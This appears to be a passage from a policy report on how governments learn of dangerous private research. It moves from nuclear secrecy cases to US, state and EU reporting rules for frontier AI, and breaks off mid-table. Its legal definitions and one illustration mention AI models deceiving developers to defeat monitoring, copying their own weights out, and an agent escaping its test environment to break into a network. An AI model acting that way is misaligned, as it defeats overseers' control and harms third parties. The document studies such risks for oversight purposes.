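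*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how the draft reached the government. In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor asked DeVolpi, Marsh and two colleagues, all physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which the Energy Department funds, to check the article. They found serious technical errors and no quantitative information about the weapon's parts, and concluded that a country starting from the article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. Most of them thought it harmless to publish, but one telephoned the editor to warn that it might encourage somebody to start research.

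Another copy went to Ron Siegel, a graduate student, who passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens telephoned the magazine and urged the editors not to print the article. When they refused, he gave his copy to the Energy Department and told the editors. The department did not respond immediately. In early March, shortly before the deadline for the April issue, the editors themselves sent the department the final version and asked it to check the facts.

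The department objected that the article contained Restricted Data, and on 8 March the government asked a federal court to block it. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Officials had obtained a court order within a few weeks of receiving the draft.

The government argued that public facts could become Restricted Data when someone drew them together, and that publishing the result would help other countries build the bomb. It did not claim that Morland had seen secret documents. Warren accepted that some of Morland's material was public, but he said the article also contained concepts that he could not find elsewhere and that he judged vital to the weapon's operation.

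To win the case, officials had to confirm that Morland was broadly right. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, stated in an affidavit that the article correctly described the general principles of a hydrogen bomb. The House committee later said that releasing his affidavit and a similar one by a weapons consultant was a serious breach of security. DeVolpi and his colleagues complained about this in a letter to a senator in April, and the department classified the letter.

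Other people kept finding the same information. Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, had already written a paper in 1978 based on a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos, and the department had classified the paper. In 1979 he returned to the library and copied a second document. A librarian who saw him at work discovered that the department had declassified that document by mistake.

Charles Hansen, an amateur interested in nuclear weapons, then wrote an eighteen-page letter arguing that government scientists had published the same concepts years before. He sent it to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The department classified the letter, and the government went to court to stop *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing it. But on 16 September 1979 *The Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper that had another copy, published the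 whole letter. With the information in print, the Justice Department dropped its case against *The Progressive*.

The injunction delayed Morland's article by about half a year, which DeVolpi and colleagues call the longest prior restraint in American history. It also brought the article far more attention than a small magazine could have given it. In 1980 the Energy Department still called the Act effective because judges had enforced it against both publications. Representative McCloskey replied that the law had failed because it had not suppressed the information.

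### SILEX, 2001

The Australian company SILEX Systems developed a method of enriching uranium called SILEX, short for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. USEC, an American enrichment company, later acquired the method. It seemed likely to be cheaper than the gas diffusion plants and centrifuges then in use. It could help a country fuel power stations, but also make bomb material.

On 26 June 2001 the Energy Department announced that it had classified some privately produced information about the process as Restricted Data. Secrecy News, a bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists, reported in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) that this was the first notice under the department's 1998 rule for classifying private data. An official called the classification process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the decision.

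The government knew about SILEX well before the June 2001 notice. In November 1999, President Clinton wrote to Congress about nuclear cooperation with Australia on the process. By June 2001 the companies were already working with the government, so the notice set the terms of secrecy for a known project.

The work continued after classification. The companies could no longer publish the protected details, but they lost little by this because companies normally keep valuable industrial processes secret anyway. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant to use the method.

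SILEX was the first private information the government classified under the 1998 procedure, but not the first it classified under the Act. Secrecy News later described it as the only case ever under the Act, then corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's classification office, remembered at least one other, involving a technology similar to a government method that uses lasers to separate isotopes in a metal vapour. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the office, recalled that officials had also treated some of KMS's laser-fusion technology as classified in the early 1970s. Decisions before the 1998 procedure needed no public notice, so nobody outside the government can be sure how many there were.

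Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 notice from the Atomic Energy Commission. It instructed "any person" working on methods of separating isotopes to notify the Commission once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on secrecy and reporting. This resembled a duty to give notice, but it applied only after the researcher had shown that the method worked. It also depended on private researchers knowing about the notice and choosing to respond.

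### What brought the work to light

In all four cases, officials learned of the work from the people doing it or from someone who had received it from them. Inspections uncovered none of the projects, though they sometimes uncover breaches at registered pathogen laboratories. The delay before officials learned of the work ranged from none for the centrifuge companies that asked first to about six months for Morland's research. The delay for KMS is harder to measure because Brueckner's early calculations were partly a government project. He reported his result within about a year of the Novosibirsk conference.

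Patents and contracts helped the government detect private research less than their place in the law would suggest. None of the four cases came to light through a patent application. The no-cost contract with KMS and the centrifuge permits gave officials control over work they already knew about. Contracts did help indirectly, because Brueckner's consulting work had taught him that compression was a sensitive subject and had given him contacts at the Commission. A researcher with no government past would have lacked that knowledge and those contacts.

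The cases also cannot show how often private work escaped notice, because a project that nobody reported would leave no public record. Weston-Dawkes said there was "a long history" of officials approaching private researchers whose work might need classifying, but he did not say how officials found them.

The companies that came forward each wanted something from the government. The centrifuge firms wanted data, Brueckner wanted permission and patents, and the owners of SILEX needed the government's cooperation to use their process in the United States. *The Progressive* wanted only a check of its facts, and the Department of Energy would probably have received the draft from Rathjens even if the editors had not sent it. Hansen wanted publicity, and by the time the government learned of his letter, he had sent out enough copies to defeat an injunction.

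## The US rule on reporting large AI training runs, 2023 to 2025

The federal government got further with AI than with Part 26, the permit rule for private nuclear research that it never issued. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies training or planning to train the largest AI models, and that September it proposed making the reports quarterly. The reporting duty applied even to models that a company never released, so it is the closest the United States has come to a compulsory federal pre-use notice for AI. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the duty in January 2025, before the quarterly rule took effect.

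### Section 4.2 of the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce ninety days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous requests.

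The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about the results;
- any large computing cluster, with its location and total computing power, even if the owner trained no models on it.

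Until the government could write guidance on testing, Biden also required companies to report any test results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself or spread.

In section 4.2, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. These reports would have given officials a source of information besides the developer.

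### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on AI that Biden could use, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets presidents steer industry for national defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the reporting duty to section 705 of the act. That section allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect records and premises, and to take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department usually uses this power to survey industries that supply the military, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

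Section 705 let the Commerce Department ask companies about their training runs but not stop a run, whatever it learned. The FDA, by contrast, can put a drug trial on hold. The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, according to Legis1, which follows bills in Congress, though a wilful refusal can also bring up to a year in prison. A training run large enough to report costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so the fine alone would have been little deterrent.

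### Why the trigger was an amount of computing

The definition of a dual-use foundation model is hard to use as a reporting trigger, because nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Biden therefore set an interim compute threshold that required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs, and the total number of operations depends on how many chips the company uses, how fast they work and for how long. The interim threshold for reporting a cluster was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size would need a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical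 capacity, so the job would take weeks.

A company knows roughly how much computing a run will need before it starts, because it has to buy or rent the chips, but it can't yet know what the model will be able to do. Officials can also check a claimed total against the number of chips and the length of the run. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, and the expense of that computing keeps small companies and most universities below the threshold.

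For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The same cluster could reach that total in about 17 minutes. The lower threshold implies that the same amount of computing can be more dangerous in some fields than in others.

### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department issued its survey on 26 January 2024, and Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, announced it at Stanford University that day. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety results. Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that companies would have thirty days to respond, and that Raimondo regarded any company unwilling to comply as "a red flag".

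The public knows little about companies' answers to the survey. In July 2024 Bullock and colleagues could find no published details of what the survey required. That September the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that major AI developers and providers of computing power had sent in their first responses. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirmed that companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and clusters capable of training them. The department gave no names, numbers or findings. Section 705 forbids it to publish such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

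Officials received advance notice of some training runs, but nobody outside the government can judge how complete the notice was or whether anyone acted on it.

### The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed

On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed making the survey a permanent requirement. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would cover American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including universities and research centres, as well as anyone located in the United States.

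| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Email the Bureau about any run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that is under way or planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the Bureau's questions about training, weights, test results and other risks | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after the Bureau points it out |
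| Clarify an answer | 7 days, unless the Bureau grants more time |
| After a report, confirm that there is nothing new | Each quarter, for seven quarters |

The Commerce rule gave a company thirty days to answer questions, whereas the FDA has thirty days to object to a drug trial. Under the Commerce rule, a company could have started training before it first emailed the department.

Companies that could organise a large run quickly would have given officials the least warning, because notices would have been due only on set dates. A company that planned in April to begin a run in October would have had to report it on 15 April, six months ahead. But if it decided on 1 May to start on 20 May, its next notice would have been due on 15 July, eight weeks into the run, and its detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August or later.

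The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. A range starting at zero is odd after a compulsory survey, and the Bureau may have kept it vague to protect what companies had told it. The Bureau also wrote that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was designed for the next generation of models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, later estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had passed the threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

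The proposed rule didn't require companies to report accidents. In its comment, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged the Bureau to require companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it. Under the proposed rule, a company might have told the government about such behaviour only when it next answered the Bureau's questions. The institute also wanted raw data from red-team tests, including anomalous results, since a company's own summary might leave them out.

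### Did the President have the power?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned the use of the Defense Production Act from the start. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act to address shortages of physical goods and that Biden had stretched it into a power to regulate AI. Other critics objected that the Act exists to promote production rather than restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency.

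Bullock and colleagues found these last two arguments weak. Section 705 doesn't require an emergency. At most, it requires that the information bear on national defence, which Congress has defined broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They also treat safety testing as an ordinary part of making a sophisticated product, and cite a 2018 survey of suppliers for the Air Force's C-17 aircraft, which had more than ten pages on physical and cyber security. Nothing in the reporting duty restricted production, which answers the complaint about restriction.

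The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2024) own justification for the rule stayed close to the Act. It reasoned that weapons makers would need reliable AI models that foreign hackers could not sabotage, and that the government had to know who was building such models and how well they worked. It presented the rule as a way to protect both national defence and American technological leadership.

The harder objection is that the reporting duty had no end date. Past surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". Bullock and colleagues concede that this was unusual. They also note that President George H. W. Bush, when he signed the Act's renewal in 1992, called its use for peacetime surveys an inappropriate intrusion into the lives of business owners. His remark does not bind a court, but it suggests that a judge might have been more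 willing to uphold the January survey than a permanent quarterly rule. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the revocation came before any court had ruled.

### Is computing a good measure of danger?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a less reliable guide to what it can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, V3, that rivalled leading American ones on many tests, and outside estimates put its training at roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers by computing for longer on each question, which a training total doesn't count. The proposed rule also applied the threshold to each "training run", whereas Biden's order had applied it to all the computing used to train a model.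 A company that improved one model through several runs could have argued that none of them crossed the threshold.

Defenders reply that the threshold was only meant to decide who had to answer questions. A company above it could train a model without first showing that it was harmless, and if the model turned out to be harmless, the company lost only some staff time. The FDA's trigger is just as crude, because a sponsor must file before the first human dose of a gentle drug as well as a toxic one. This is a good answer to the objection that the threshold catches safe models, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, whose developers would have had no duty to report.

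Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to update the threshold regularly. The Bureau expected its updates to limit the number of companies covered as the technology spread, which suggests that it planned to raise the threshold. But if developers need less computing each year to reach a given ability, a threshold meant to track danger would have to fall. A lower threshold would cover more and smaller companies, and the rule would lose its main attraction, which was that it applied to only a handful of rich ones.

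The Bureau had a strong case that the rule as drafted would not burden companies much. It estimated that compliance would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 330 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time. A leak might have done more harm than the paperwork, because the government would have held, in one place, the locations of the largest clusters and descriptions of how each company guarded its model weights. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

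### What remains

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department never finalised its quarterly reporting rule, and *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, still describes the rule as a proposal.

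The legal power behind the survey, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, outlived the order, but it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions with no expiry date, and section 705 is not among them. Most of the Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A stopgap bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) that August included an extension. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) announced that Trump had signed a stopgap on 2 September, extending a broad range of expiring authorities. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he was still using the Act in October, for oil production.

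In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal that would keep the Act in force until September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also raise the fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000, according to Legis1. If section 705 remains in force, a future president could send AI companies another compulsory survey without a new law.

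In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to new models thirty days before public release, Defense One (2026) reported. The order also forbids agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance. The threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law, where California and New York both used it in 2025 to define which models their own rules cover.

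## What AI developers must tell governments now

Since 1 January 2026, the companies that train the largest AI models have had to tell California about serious incidents and about the risks of using those models in-house. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect a year later. The European Union requires companies to notify it about very large models, and the notice can be due before a model is released. None of these laws requires a developer to wait for an official answer about a new model before its own staff start using it.

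### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is the threshold from Biden's 2023 order, but SB 53 also counts the computing used in later fine-tuning. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into several runs, as it might have done under the Commerce Department's proposed rule. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

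The law firm DLA Piper expected the act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Much of it concerns what developers must publish. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer must also publish a report on a new model before or when it gives third parties access. Giving outsiders the model only for testing does not trigger this requirement. Officials learn nothing from these reports about a model that stays inside the company.

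Every three months, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

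The summaries must cover the assessments a developer has made, but SB 53 doesn't say how often to make those assessments. The developer's framework must explain how it manages risk from internal use, so the developer chooses how often to assess. It must then keep to that choice, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The developer can also replace the three-month interval between summaries with another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. Even three months can be too long, because a model could go from first internal use to announcement between two summaries. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it.

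Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
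- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's network and copies files, and the victim spends $5 million repairing the damage. Nobody is hurt and nobody steals the model's weights. It is doubtful that a catastrophic risk has materialised, because the definition starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion. Whether the developer must report the incident then depends mostly on whether the agent deceived it. If the agent hid its actions from the developer, and the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more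 likely, the developer must report it. If the agent used an internet connection that someone had left open, the developer could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. Several incidents in 2026 raised this question in practice.

The same gap exists for stolen model weights. If a spy copied a model and took it abroad, the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt as a result. The act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which also covers stolen weights that lead to loss of property.

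Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. The law gives it no power to inspect a developer or stop a model.

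Members of the public may also report incidents to the office, so the victim of a break-in could report it before the developer does. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken the act. If such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

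SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them the way the Sunshine Project requested files from Texas A&M. The office must instead publish an anonymised annual report, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### New York and Illinois

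Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The last changes brought it closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Most of the Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers need not publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

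Both states copied California's compute threshold, revenue test and four kinds of critical safety incident, so they will hear about the same events as California, only sooner. The break-in in the example above would raise the same doubts there.

New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline, but they start the clock differently from California. California's SB 53 counts from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could say that it was still investigating. The FDA's fifteen-day deadline for drug sponsors leaves similar room. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill behind the final act, gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company might still argue that the clock starts only when it makes its own determination. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence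 Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed act, counts the 72 hours only from reasonable belief.

Large developers must send New York and Illinois a summary of internal-use assessments every three months, as in California. But New York and Illinois let a company change the interval only if the state office agrees.

Unlike California, both also bar large frontier developers, from January 2027, from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the costs. This is the only filing that the three state laws require before the work begins. Under S. 8828 the statement lasts two years, or until the information materially changes or the model passes to a new owner. It must name the company, its addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials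 can contact, but it need not describe a model, a training run or a planned internal use. A select agent registration, by comparison, lists the germs, the rooms, the people and the research.

New York could require more. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the act, and a developer's statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could try to require an entry for each new model, though a company might object that the legislature intended a register of companies. If a developer fails to file or files false information, the office can take action against it after notice and a hearing, in addition to the act's other penalties.

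A company could also avoid New York's act for as long as it kept a model in-house, because the act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model trained in Texas and used only by the company's staff in Washington would fall outside the act until its release, and outside the Illinois filing duty for the same reason. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws together have set a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their models in these states as well as everywhere else, but that reasoning applies to models on sale.

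From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, giving the state a source of information other than the developer's own account. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the act's other transparency rules, and may see unredacted documents, although the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must send the state a redacted copy. Under the engrossed text, officials who ask for more still receive a redacted version, so the auditor may know things that the state does not.

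New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but, as in California, only from large developers. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists the same maximum penalties for Illinois and says only the state's Attorney General can enforce them. Illinois also protects employees who report risks, while New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

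### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Developers plan their computing well ahead, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines ask them to estimate the total before a large training run begins. A notice can therefore be due at about the time training starts.

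The developer may argue in the notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and it need not stop training while the Commission decides. The Commission has more power over models already on the European market, and can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The duty applies only to companies that place models on the EU market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that never meant to sell a model in Europe would not have to file anything. The law is less clear for a company that plans to sell a model there but first uses it internally for months, because under the Commission's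 guidelines a model's life, and the duties that go with it, begin with the large training run.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the EU's definition, a single death is enough to make an incident serious, and so is serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has endorsed as a way to comply, adds deadlines. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside system. They have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. The invented agent's break-in to a company's network would come much closer to meeting the EU's definition than California's. Meta refused to sign the code, but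 the act still requires it to report serious incidents.

The EU's fines are far larger than the American ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
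|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Filing before the work | None | Statement about the company | Statement about the company | Notice about the model, within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or knowing that it will |
| Regular summary of internal-use risk | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | No equivalent |
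| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

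### The June 2026 executive order

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI while these laws were being passed. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 relies instead on developers' consent. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a developer may submit a model to the government for evaluation, and officials use classified benchmarks to test its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the director of the National Security Agency then designates it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these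 partners together, but the order contains no criteria for selecting them.

Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and the cut to 30 was a compromise between officials who worried about national security and those who opposed regulation. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release its model whatever the tests show. However, the Mondaq summary suggests that a company that refuses to take part could face scrutiny over national security and damage to its reputation.

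The thirty days count back from the first outside release, so the order does not guarantee officials access to a model while it is in internal use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, with a release to about 50 organisations. Even if Anthropic had followed the procedure in full, the government could have received access as late as 8 March, thirty days before the announcement and twelve days after internal use began. A company that kept a model in-house for a year could wait eleven months before giving the government access.

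The order also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This instruction created no new offence and no duty to report.

### Whether nuclear and pathogen laws already cover AI

Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the select agent rules requires an AI developer to give notice of its work. In a 2024 memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and colleagues examined whether existing laws would let the government track and license advanced AI. They judged use of the Atomic Energy Act "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation and use of the Federal Select Agent Program "unlikely". Their list deliberately included far-fetched candidates, and they ranked the select agent program last.

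The Atomic Energy Act comes closer because it controls information. If Restricted Data includes private ideas, no matter who has them, it plausibly includes a weapon design that a chatbot works out from published physics. Giving a user that design, or publishing the weights of a model that reliably produces it, could then count as a disclosure. Prosecutors would again have trouble proving intent, because a developer may not know what its model can derive. Even on the broadest reading, the Act would cover only what the model reveals about nuclear weapons and certain nuclear materials. It would not require a company to announce a training run or report an agent that attacks a hospital's computers.

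The duty to report nuclear inventions within 180 days might apply to a company whose AI model found a better way to enrich uranium. But federal courts have held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. Officials might therefore have to argue that the duty applied to the employee who gave the model the problem or recognised the answer, and no court has settled the question.

The select agent rules apply to germs, toxins and certain genetic material that a laboratory physically holds, so they do not cover a model that can describe how to make a listed virus more harmful. The rules apply once somebody makes the virus, and they then bind the laboratory.

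Other powers in the memorandum are more useful for notice. Bullock and colleagues thought the government reasonably likely to make further use of conditions on federal contracts and of the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department used for its 2024 survey. Contract conditions could work much like the rules on gain-of-function research, binding only developers that want government money. Bullock and colleagues also thought the Federal Trade Commission, which can order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry, might track AI development but was unlikely to license it. Officials would have to start such a study themselves, so it could not warn them about work they had not thought to ask about.

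### Bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House's AI task force, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and later split it up. The part on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verifiers.

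In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December. Other parts of the package had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor. On 16 September Representative Sam Liccardo of California and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

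The FRONTIER Act could reduce the notice that governments now receive. Trahan's office said the act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The duties Saxena lists include incident reports but no regular summary of risk from internal use. If the final act did not require such a summary and replaced the state laws entirely, the quarterly summaries would end. The independent reviewers might make up for part of the loss if they could examine models before release and had to tell officials what they found.

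Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, in consultation with developers and other experts, and would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

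Moran's bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as accidents. If a developer discovered in testing that a new model could find and exploit flaws in banking software, it would have seven days to report this, even if nobody had been harmed. If the company tested its models before giving them to staff, the government could hear before internal use began, or at least in its first week. But the company could also start using the model on the day of the discovery. A developer that tested late or carelessly would have nothing to report until something went wrong.

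Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give the government a power closer to the FDA's clinical hold. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that officials could block the release of certain models they judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the draft would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by 14 September, and they still disagreed over who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. A power to block releases would make officials examine a model before the public could use it, but it would not cover models the company was already using internally unless tests were also required before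 internal use.

CNA reported that Anthropic has quietly pitched its own safety bill to lawmakers, so one of the companies that would have to file reports is also proposing the terms.

The October plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation has a different trigger, a company's use of AI to build new models, which release-based rules are especially likely to miss. Officials would get advance notice only if companies had to disclose before using a model for this research. If companies disclosed at fixed intervals, as in California, officials would learn of the work while it was under way.

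| Proposal | What would start the duty or power | Would the government hear before internal use? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training a frontier model, and safety incidents | Possibly, through published plans and outside review; incident reports would come afterwards | In committee, September 2026 |
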